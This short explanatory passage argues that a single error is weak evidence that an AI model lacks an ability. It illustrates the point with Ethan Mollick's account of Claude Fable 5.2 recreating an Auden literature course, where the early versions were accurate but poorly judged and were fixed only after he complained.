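A single error is evidence that an ability is unreliable, which is a good reason to check a model's output, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. Failure that continues after several rewordings, a worked example and more time to reason is much better evidence of that, though only for the ability tested, not for intelligence as a whole. Miscounting the keys in an image, for example, is evidence about a model's vision but not about its mathematics.

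Some of the remaining gaps may not appear as errors. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He thinks that Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, and that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a way that would be fun. Fable drew on Auden's published scholarship, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked the work himself and with other AI systems. But the first version was a joyless website with fifteen weeks of tests, a flaw that a count of false statements would not have detected. The next was a childish game in which the reader had to ring bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only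 after Mollick complained.
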